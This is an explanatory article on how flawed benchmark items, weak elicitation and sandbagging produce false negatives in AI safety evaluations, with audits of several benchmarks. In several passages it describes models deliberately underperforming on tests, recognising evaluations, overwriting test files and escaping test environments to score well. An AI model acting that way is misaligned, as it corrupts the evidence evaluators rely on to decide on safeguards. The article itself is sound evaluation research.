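# False negatives in AI safety benchmarks: how flawed test items can make an unsafe model look safe

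## What a safety test decides and what a false negative is

AI safety benchmarks are sets of questions and tasks that developers, governments and independent evaluators use to judge whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Some test knowledge, such as the steps in making a pathogen. Others give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a practice network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to help decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections.

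A false negative is a test result of "no danger" for a model that has the danger being tested for. In medicine, it is a clear test result for a patient who is sick. In AI safety testing, an ordinary fault can produce one, such as a wrong answer key, a task that nobody could complete, or a scoring program that misses harmful output. Each of these is an item defect, meaning a fault in an item, its answer key, its environment or its scoring, rather than a limit of the model. An item is one question, task or scenario in a benchmark, together with its answer key or scoring rule.

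### From items to a release decision

Designers of a safety test should start from the decision it will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends first establishing what that decision is, such as whether to release a model, and who will make it. Designers then describe the threat, identify the ability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and set the threshold at which that ability becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, the attacker is a software developer who works inside a piece of critical infrastructure but has no expertise in cybersecurity. The threshold is the ability to write code that moves through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts, so a model can be dangerous even if it fails 90% of the time.

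Evaluators cannot run the real attack as a test, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, feasible tasks on which performance should track the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that developers leave a safety buffer by setting the pass condition short of the threshold, because abilities may grow before the next test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a developer uses test scores to decide whether a model needs safeguards. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. It reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group may find that the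 model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it may ask for deeper study, such as expert probing or laboratory trials. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

A false negative causes harm on that last path. A high score leads experts to examine the model, and they may find that the test overstated the danger, but a low score can end the inquiry. The framework directs the group to weigh other evidence, including the soundness of the test methods, but that evidence won't include flaws in test items that nobody has looked for.

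These procedures are changing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use and then to the public.

A rule-out evaluation is a test whose low score is used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this reasoning an inability argument and notes that developers were relying primarily on such arguments at the time. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), the proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous task, are adequate only if a model's failure to exceed the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern.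 *Declare and Justify* (2024) similarly says that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. A defective item violates this condition because a model can fail it and still be able to do the dangerous task.

Developers have already been unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in some models. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether capabilities fell "sufficiently far below" its thresholds for a lower standard of protection, ASL-2, to remain appropriate. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 standard because it could not rule out that the model needed this protection, though it had not established that it did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI likewise wrote that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming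 model, Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Both developers recognized their own doubt and added protection, but a false negative would have hidden the reason for that doubt.

Thresholds may also matter less than they used to. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that since February 2026 has put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out tests and more on an overall assessment of risk. Defective items can still distort that assessment, even if it doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

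### Capability, safeguard and behaviour items

Whether a high or low score is reassuring depends on the kind of item. A capability item tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a low score is reassuring. A safeguard item tests whether a model withholds harmful help, so a high refusal rate is reassuring. A behaviour item tests whether a model acts harmfully when it has the chance, so a low rate of harmful acts is reassuring, provided the model was able to act.

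*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why one kind of result cannot replace another. A model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned, and a model can also break rules without being dangerous.

Mixing up the kinds of test can produce false negatives even when the items have no flaws. If a model could answer a capability item but refuses, the refusal counts as a failure and the model looks incapable. An attacker who later gets past the refusals can still use the capability. OpenAI therefore aims to run its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

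Behaviour items have the opposite problem, because inability can look like good conduct. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined AI agents that operate a phone and counted how often they acted unsafely, acted safely or did nothing useful. In 200 cases, the researchers removed the screenshots that the agents rely on. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the cases where the agents did act, the unsafe share fell only from roughly 20% to roughly 18%, which suggests that the agents had become less able but hardly any more careful.

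### Verdict against truth

Any test result can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For a single capability item, such as a task to exploit a flaw in a program, the four possibilities are as follows.

| | The item records a success | The item records a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can do the task** | True positive | **False negative**: the ability is there and the score misses it |
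| **The model cannot do the task** | False positive: the model guessed, cheated or had memorised the answer | True negative |

On a safeguard item, a false negative is a harmful answer that the grader (the program, model or person that scores the response) marks as a refusal. On a behaviour item, it is a harmful act that the scoring misses.

The same table applies to the decision as a whole, with different consequences.

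| | Verdict: at or above the threshold | Verdict: below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | True positive: the developer adds safeguards or withholds the model | **False negative**: the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs |
| **The model is not dangerous** | False positive: the developer restricts a harmless model | True negative: the developer releases a harmless model |

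Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict test restricts useful models and may have lost its credibility by the time a real risk appears. A missed danger, however, may harm people who had no part in the decision.

Papers on coding benchmarks sometimes use "false negative" differently, to mean that a benchmark's tests rejected a correct program. In a benchmark of everyday bug fixes, such a rejection underrates a useful skill and has no bearing on danger. "Spurious failure" is a clearer name for a failed attempt caused by a defect in the item rather than by the model's lack of ability. One spurious failure on a capability item seldom changes a verdict, but enough of them can pull the total below the threshold and make the whole decision a false negative.

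### An example with 50 tasks

Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to a model if it solves at least 50% of a set of 50 hacking tasks. It solves 24, or 48%, which is below the threshold, so the developer prepares to release the model without the extra safeguards.

A reviewer then finds that six of the tasks are unsolvable. For example, the target server might never start in one task, and the file with the answer might be missing from another. No model could have solved these tasks, so the six failures are not evidence about this model's ability. The simplest correction is to exclude them, which raises the model's score to 24 of 44 valid tasks, or 54.5%, and reverses the verdict.

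The model and the number of tasks it solved have not changed. Whether defects change the verdict depends on how many there are relative to the score's distance from the threshold. Even three unsolvable tasks would have been enough here, since 24 of 47 is 51.1%. For a model that had solved only 15 tasks, removing the same six defective tasks would have raised the score from 30% to 34.1% and left the verdict unchanged.

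In November 2025, METR, an independent evaluator, published its assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. At a 50% success rate, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR reviewed many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found that some failures were spurious because the tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the agent lacked. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%.

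The conclusion stood because the margin was wide. METR was assessing whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous within six months, and it judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what its threat scenarios required. METR also warned that its procedure was highly biased because it had investigated only failed runs. Checking only failed runs finds defects that lowered the score but misses any that raised it.

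### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A capable model can also fail a sound item, sometimes because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of memory error. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning better tools and a better program around it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

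The other cause is that a model may recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists two responses: finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

All three causes produce a low score, but they need different remedies. A defective item has to be repaired, and a better scaffold will not help if the server never starts. Weak elicitation calls for more work on the set-up around the model. Sandbagging requires evidence about the model itself, which repairing items will not provide.

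METR checked for each cause separately. Besides removing the seven tasks, it tried two other scaffolds, and both appeared to do worse than its own. It also examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no sign of sandbagging, though it said it had no great way to rule sandbagging out. The causes can be hard to separate. When a task assumes a tool that the agent lacks, one evaluator may call the task defective and another may blame the set-up. Either way, the failure should not count as evidence that the agent lacks the ability being tested.

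### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

When a model succeeds on an item, the evaluator has seen at least one way it can reach the answer. To infer inability from a failure, the evaluator must assume that the item was sound, the elicitation was adequate and the model made a genuine effort. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. OpenAI similarly treats any one-time elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

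A hypothetical example shows how item defects affect this balance. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability solves a sound task 80% of the time, and a model without it passes by luck 2% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 40 (0.80 / 0.02), and a failure divides them by about 5 (0.98 / 0.20). If 12% of the tasks are unsolvable, as in the 50-task example, and the evaluator doesn't know which, both success rates fall by the same proportion, to 70.4% and 1.76%. A success still multiplies the odds by 40, but a failure now divides them by only about 3.3 (0.9824 / 0.296). Unsolvable tasks therefore weaken the evidence from failures, which a rule-out argument depends on.

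Successes can also mislead. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time. If a knowledgeable model answers correctly 90% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that a model has the knowledge by only 3.6, and success is no longer stronger evidence than failure. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of the capital of Laos, which is much easier to pick from a list than to name unprompted. Success has the greatest advantage as evidence on open-ended tasks that a model can hardly pass by accident.

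Fifty failures can make up for the weakness of each one as evidence only if they have separate causes. A single faulty server image, poor scaffold or decision by the model to hold back can produce all fifty, in which case they add little to the evidence from the first. This is why METR compared its low score with earlier models, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations before relying on it. Barnett and Thiergart would still not call the result an upper bound, but they allow a narrower claim where the risk is misuse by people: evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do.

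## Which defects make a model look safer than it is

An item defect can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the kind of defect and what the item tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy score on tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the evaluation records a success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

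Each condition can fail in two ways. The score is too low when the task is impossible or finished work earns no credit, and too high when the task has a shortcut or unfinished work earns credit.

Other auditors sort defects by cause. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) lists ambiguity, incorrect answer keys and grading issues for written questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, tests with low coverage and misleading prompts. In that audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. Neither list includes weak prompts, which give a model no real occasion to misbehave and matter a great deal in safety testing. The classification used here combines the two lists and adds weak prompts and broken environments, which makes seven kinds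 of defect.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that the task is defective. In the audit rubric from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the test is whether a competent developer, reading only the prompt, could reliably produce a passing solution. If so, an agent that overlooked a clear requirement or ran out of time because of a poor strategy is at fault. The task is defective if the agent needed information it had no way to discover, even if the agent's work was also flawed.

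### Keys, questions and instructions

A wrong answer key on a test of dangerous knowledge penalises the models that know the most. For example, if the key to a quiz lists six as the number of legs on a spider, a model that correctly answers "eight" loses the mark, and a model that thinks spiders are insects gains one. The key for a safeguard item is a label showing whether the model should refuse. If a harmful request is labelled harmless, the grader will count a harmful answer as helpful.

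An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable answer, but the answer key lists only one. For example, a model might name the most populous city in a region when the question's writer meant the largest by land area. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. One question is about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, two correct queries can give different results, because one returns all of the tied countries and the other returns only one.

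An underspecified question leaves out something that the scoring depends on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that told an agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it. The tests looked for the script in one particular place, so an agent that saved a correct script in another sensible place would fail.

An ambiguous safeguard item can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A user who asks how to get rid of a mole may mean an animal in the garden or a spot on the skin. If the grader is looking for unsafe medical advice and the model talks about the garden, the response counts as safe even though the medical case was never tested. A grader who assumes the medical meaning might instead mark harmless gardening advice as a violation.

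Misleading instructions cause a different problem, because following them lowers the score. According to Anthropic, METR found several tasks in its time-horizon benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that ignored the stated goal therefore did better than models that followed it. This kind of defect can also lead a benchmark to rank two models in the wrong order.

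### Scoring that is too strict or checks too little

Overly strict scoring rejects correct answers for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Truong describes a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, whose grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. Because Anthropic made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the original shortfall came from strict grading alone.

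Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record a failure. They took 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the 150 attempts, the agent had done acceptable work that the scoring rejected. For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and still failed. The rate ranged from 5 of 23 recorded failures in WebArena, which compares answers with fixed text, to none of 24 in WorkArena, which checks the records that the agent was supposed to change.

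On safeguard and behaviour items, a strict grader can make a model look more or less safe than it is, depending on what the grader is strict about. Suppose a model has to keep a surprise party secret, and the grader checks only for the words "surprise party". The model tells the guest of honour that everyone is gathering at six for her birthday. This gives the secret away, but the grader records a pass because its definition of a leak is too narrow. A grader that recognises only one form of refusal would make the opposite error by counting "I'd rather not say" as a leak.

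Scoring that checks too little usually exaggerates ability. A test that asks an agent to sort a thousand photographs into folders by date, but checks only that the folders exist, will pass an agent that creates empty folders. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical security benchmark whose grader counts any crash as the discovery of a flaw. An agent writes a buggy testing tool, the tool crashes, and the agent gets credit for the crash. Software tests can also pass work that falls short of ordinary standards. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, agents on 18 real coding tasks often wrote working code that developers could not use without changes.

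However, a score that exaggerates a model's ability at the set task doesn't always exaggerate its danger. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that in a security test, cheating and competence draw on the same skill. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to steal the answers has failed to do the task, but it has shown that it can break out. An evaluator who corrects this false positive by simply deleting the success may introduce a false negative about the model's danger.

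The same fault can make a model look safer when the correct action is the safe one. Suppose an office agent must lock the door before it leaves, and the grader checks only that it sent the lock command. If the bolt jams and the agent does not look, it gets credit for a safe action it never completed. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, has a version of this problem. Some of its airline tasks involve a request that the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and decline, but the grader checks little more than whether the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

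A grader that checks only the intended result can also miss harm the agent does while completing the task. Zhu and colleagues point out that OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, checks only the parts of the system that matter to the task. An agent could delete an unrelated folder while changing the requested setting and still pass.

### Broken environments and weak prompts

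A broken environment prevents an agent from finishing a task even when it takes the right steps. The agent might open the right document, choose the right settings and send the job to a simulated printer that has no driver. Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures and found that 4.7% came from broken tasks. One task required an agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another, one search engine returned an error and the next presented a CAPTCHA.

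Written questions can fail in a similar way, because the connection between the evaluator and the model is part of the test environment. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI put the same science questions to the model GLM-4.6 through 15 commercial providers. The model scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. Empty or truncated replies are among the causes of such differences. An empty reply counts as a lack of knowledge on a capability item, and a careless grader may count it as a refusal on a safeguard item.

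In items that test behaviour, a broken environment removes the opportunity to misbehave. If a test of respect for privacy leaves a diary on a shared drive, and the diary file fails to load, every model will appear to respect privacy. The end result alone doesn't reveal the problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's reasoning often shows intent before its actions do, so a record of the reasoning may show that an agent looked for the diary and couldn't open it.

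A prompt that is too weak or too artificial can mislead even if the key, the environment and the grader all work. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its AI sales assistant will give discounts against the rules. The simulated customer asks politely once, accepts the first "no" and leaves, so the model scores perfectly. A real customer might claim to be the manager's brother or ask ten times in different words, and the item doesn't test whether the model would resist that pressure.

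Artificial details are a separate weakness. A shop called Test Shop, with one product and a customer called User 1, may lead a model to recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes recognise tests: after long searches, agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, worked out that they were being tested and looked for the benchmark's specification online. Recognition threatened to raise the score in that case, but on an item that tests for unsafe behaviour, it would be more likely to hide that behaviour.

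### Which way each defect pushes the verdict

The table shows which way each defect usually skews the result. "Safer" means the model looks safer than it is, so the defect can contribute to a false negative.

| Defect | Capability item | Safeguard item | Behaviour item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Safer, unless the model shares the key's mistake | Safer if the label calls a harmful request harmless | Safer if the label calls a harmful act acceptable |
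| Ambiguous or underspecified question | Safer | Either way, depending on the reading that the grader assumes | Either way, depending on what the model may reasonably think it is allowed to do |
| Misleading instructions | Safer | Safer if they steer the model away from the harmful request | Safer if they steer the model away from the harmful act; more dangerous if they seem to permit it |
| Overly strict scoring | Safer | Safer if strict about what counts as harmful help; more dangerous if strict about what counts as refusal | Safer if strict about what counts as a harmful act; more dangerous if strict about what counts as safe conduct |
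| Scoring that checks too little | More dangerous | Safer if opening words of refusal are enough to pass | Safer if it misses side effects or credits an unfinished safe action |
| Broken environment or missing tool | Safer, unless the fault opens a shortcut | Safer if an empty reply counts as refusal | Safer, because the model cannot act |
| Prompt too weak or artificial | Safer | Safer | Safer |

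Scoring causes the most confusion, because "strict" and "lenient" mean different things for the three kinds of item. A test will miss danger if its scoring defines the dangerous outcome too narrowly. That outcome is a solved task on a capability item, harmful help on a safeguard item and a harmful act on a behaviour item.

### Errors found with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how developers report results. They gave a benchmark one point for each check it met. Of ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, met every check on tasks and outcomes, so such flaws are avoidable even in complicated environments.

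The clearest underestimate came from OSWorld's Chrome browser section. Its scoring relied on particular elements of live web pages, but the sites had since changed their layout, addresses or functions, so 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked. The researchers report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28% "in absolute terms", which means percentage points. An agent that should score 60% would therefore score 32%, whereas a relative fall of 28% would leave it at about 43%.

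The figure is probably an upper limit. Thirteen tasks out of 46 is 28.3%, so the agent would have had to complete all the broken tasks for the loss to be that large. Revising the benchmark later did not completely remove the problem. Dong and colleagues took 57 recorded failures from OSWorld-Verified and found eight in which the agent had reached a valid solution and two in which the task was broken.

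Most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured overstated what models could do. They estimate that scores on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, were about 31 percentage points too high because the test's random inputs missed cases in which the code would fail. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work.

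The case study of CVE-Bench is closest to safety testing, because the benchmark measures whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scoring counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not carried it out, which raised success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Another check counted any contact with a forbidden server as a successful attack, but agents could reach that server directly. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%.

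Reported errors do not establish that capability benchmarks generally overestimate capability, which would be the cautious direction for safety. The balance of reported errors may partly reflect which errors are easier to find. An agent that does nothing is easy to run and immediately exposes overestimates, while exposing an underestimate takes a capable agent or a known solution. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, which leaves the same bias that METR acknowledged in its own review. Neither Dong's team nor Zhu's measured the net error of a whole benchmark.

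### Whether the errors cancel out

Benchmark errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, even when they occur at the same rate, because the same rate produces more errors in the larger group of results. Suppose a test records 10 successes and 90 failures, and 10% of each are wrong. One success should have been a failure, and nine failures should have been successes, so the correct score is 18, not 10.

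Zhu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to BIRD, using an estimate that 11.65% of its reference answers are incorrect. If *p* is the recorded success rate and *e* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, the corrected rate is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. Wrongful passes and wrongful failures cancel out only when *p* is 50%. The correction raises a recorded score of 6.3% to between 14.6% and 18.4%, and lowers one of 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%. The formula probably raises weak models' scores too much, because a model that writes poor queries would fail most items even with a perfect answer key. Even so, errors that lower a score can have the largest effect when the recorded score is low, and rule-out arguments rely on low scores.

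Errors also tend to be more common in the hardest items, partly because developers build difficult benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, and models always fail unsolvable tasks. Suppose developers start with 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 50 are unsolvable, and keep only those that every model fails. If every model fails the same 10% of the 950 sound tasks, the developers keep 95 sound tasks and all 50 unsolvable ones, which raises the unsolvable share from 5% to 34%. Human review will remove some of the unsolvable tasks, but it has to catch most of them to bring the share back to 5%.

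Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, using the production records of Terminal-Bench 3. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the 639 tasks. For these 125, the researchers checked whether the task author's own solution passed, whether technical failures accounted for at least half of the failed attempts, and whether agents could pass only by tricking the scoring program.

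| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution failed | 14 |
| Technical failures dominated | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the scoring | 4 |
| Too little evidence that anyone could solve the task | 21 |
| No fault found, and the author's solution passed | 78 |

The score alone reveals little, as two tasks with a score of 0% show. On one, agents made 33 honest attempts, many of them very long, and all failed, although the author's solution worked. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

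A score of zero is a good reason to investigate a task but not to discard it. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken, but 62% of the never-passed tasks in this collection survived the checks. Some of these 78 survivors may still be broken, since the records for 53 of them contain only one run of the author's solution. A task that an agent has passed honestly can be solved, so any impossible tasks must be among those that no agent has passed. Evaluators also look among these tasks for the limits of a model's ability.

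Errors that offset each other in the total score matter most when the verdict depends on the hard items. Suppose a test has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least 40% of the hard tasks. With sound items, the model would solve 78 easy tasks and nine hard ones, for a total of 87. But lenient scoring passes the two easy tasks it failed, and broken environments block three of the hard tasks it would have solved. The total barely changes, to 86, but the score on the hard tasks falls from 45% to 30%, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

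Defects also don't affect every model equally. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen a benchmark's problems in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, because they had information that the prompts left out. A new model with the same ability but no such exposure would score lower. If an evaluator judged how dangerous the new model is by comparing it with an older one that had seen the problems, the defect would make the new model look less capable, even if the errors balanced out across the older model's results.

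## Checking questions and answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, just as if it had made a mistake. The score alone doesn't reveal the error, so someone has to work out the answer independently. In biology and chemistry, this usually requires a specialist, and evaluators have to decide which questions are worth a specialist's time.

### The order of the checks

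The simplest check is to read each question exactly as the model receives it. Truong and a group of reviewers examined suspect questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of about 14,000 questions, and found many faults that take little expertise to notice. One econometrics question refers back to a "question 21" that the model isn't given. In a chemistry question, a note on the method appears in place of the first answer option and pushes the real options down one place, so the key marks the wrong one. Some medical questions refer to a missing photograph. MMLU-Redux, a 2024 recheck of the same benchmark, had already found virology to be among the worst-affected subjects.

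Next, at least two experts answer each question separately, without seeing the key. An expert who sees the key first may find reasons to accept it, especially when the question is hard. If the experts agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the question may have more than one reasonable answer. If each question takes half an hour, two experts need a combined 300 hours to answer 300 questions. Checking a random sample takes less time and gives an estimate of the error rate, but it leaves any faults in the other questions uncorrected.

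Experts can share a mistake with the question's author, such as a belief that newer research has overturned. Someone should therefore compare each key with the published literature and record the source that supports it. When the experts, the key and the literature conflict, several people have to resolve it, ideally after hearing from the author. They should put questions they can't resolve in a separate group, because a model's failure on them is poor evidence about its knowledge.

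If a benchmark is too large for experts to read in full, statistics on how models answered can help them choose which questions to read first. Each check misses different flaws.

| Check | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each question for missing or garbled parts | A few minutes per question | A clear question with a wrong key |
| Experts answering without the key | Many hours of specialist time | Mistakes that the experts share with the author |
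| Comparing the key with the literature | Time to search, read and weigh conflicting studies | Answers known only from unpublished work |
| Statistics on many models' results | About a minute of computing per 1,000 questions, once dozens of models have taken the test | Questions that every model fails, and mistakes that most models share with the key |
| Settling disputes among several experts | Repeated discussion, including the author's time | Questions that the field itself has not settled |

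### Flagging suspect questions with statistics

Truong's method starts from a table of results with one row for each model and one column for each question. Each cell contains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Benchmark developers usually add up each row and report the total or the average. That practice makes sense if the total captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, and Truong shows what follows from this assumption. There must be a single underlying ability, and the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly must be

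P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Statisticians call this the Rasch model. It implies that a more able model has a better chance on every question, so results on any two questions should never tend to move in opposite directions. A question on which weak models do better than strong ones breaks the pattern and deserves a closer look.

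Truong uses three statistics to find such questions:

- The **item-total correlation** compares the results on one question with the models' total scores.
- The **average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with every other question in turn. It treats each right or wrong answer as falling on one side of a cut-off on a continuous scale, and estimates how strongly the underlying scales are correlated.
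- The **scalability coefficient** adds up how the question varies together with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

A negative value on any of them is a warning sign.

A wrong answer key can produce a negative correlation between being a strong model and getting the mark for a question. Suppose 40 strong and 40 weak models take a question with four options. Of the strong models, 36 reliably choose the correct option, and the other 44 models choose at random. With the right key, 37 strong and 10 weak models get the mark, and the correlation is 0.69. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, those 36 models lose the mark, only 1 strong and 10 weak models get it by chance, and the correlation falls to −0.33.

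The assumption of a single ability can also make the method flag sound questions. Truong shows that if two questions draw on skills that don't tend to occur together, their results can correlate negatively even though neither question is faulty. Refusals could have this effect in a test of dangerous knowledge. If the strongest models also refuse most often, weaker models will score higher on the most hazardous questions, and the statistics will flag those questions as faulty. An evaluator who deleted them without asking an expert would remove the test's most important questions.

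Truong first tried the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of its 997 questions as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before their revision and second after it, which shows how badly invalid questions can misplace a strong model. The three statistics found more of the invalid questions than two simpler methods did, but each missed some that the others found. An expert who reviewed the flagged questions also found 16 invalid ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

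The team then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each. In the benchmark with the best result, the experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. This figure covers only flagged questions, so it does not show how many faulty ones the method missed.

One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that tests how models respond to harmful requests. One of its items asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. "Bird" here means a woman, and the item is meant to test whether the model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better. Their misunderstanding looked like safe behaviour, and the response pattern helped to expose the problem.

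The flags become more accurate as the number and variety of models grow. Truong recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is feasible for a public benchmark with many published results. A developer that keeps its biology questions secret may have results from only a few models, most of them its own. Models with similar training also tend to make similar mistakes, so ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten unrelated models.

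A language model can screen questions before experts review them. Truong's team gave OpenAI's o1 each question with its answer key and several other models' answers. o1 judged whether the question was valid, named the type of any fault and gave a short reason for a person to check. On the first 100 questions in GSM8K, 98% of the faults it reported were real.

This result provides little evidence about wrong keys, however. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, about 28 of them because of the grading and only about one because of a wrong key. The mathematics was also easy for o1. Truong expects this first reading to work on wrong keys when leading models already score almost perfectly on the benchmark. On a difficult virology question, the checking model may also get the answer wrong.

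### Questions that every model fails

If all 80 models fail a question, its column in the table contains 80 zeros. The variance is then zero, and the correlation can't be calculated because the formula divides zero by zero. Truong's proofs apply only to questions on which results vary, so the method can't flag this one.

Short-answer questions with wrong keys are especially likely to produce all-zero results. In the four-option example, some models chose the keyed answer by luck, but hardly any model will guess the particular wrong number or name in a short-answer key. This is a serious problem in a rule-out evaluation, because marking every capable model's correct answer as wrong can hide a dangerous capability.

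A simple remedy is to have experts review every question that almost no model solves. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested this on a bioengineering benchmark with 380 multiple-choice questions. After running 21 models, they took the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved (at most three models each) and 20 that every model had solved. They mixed the two groups and asked 17 experts to judge the questions without knowing which group each came from.

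| Experts' recommendation | 20 least-solved questions | 20 questions that every model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |

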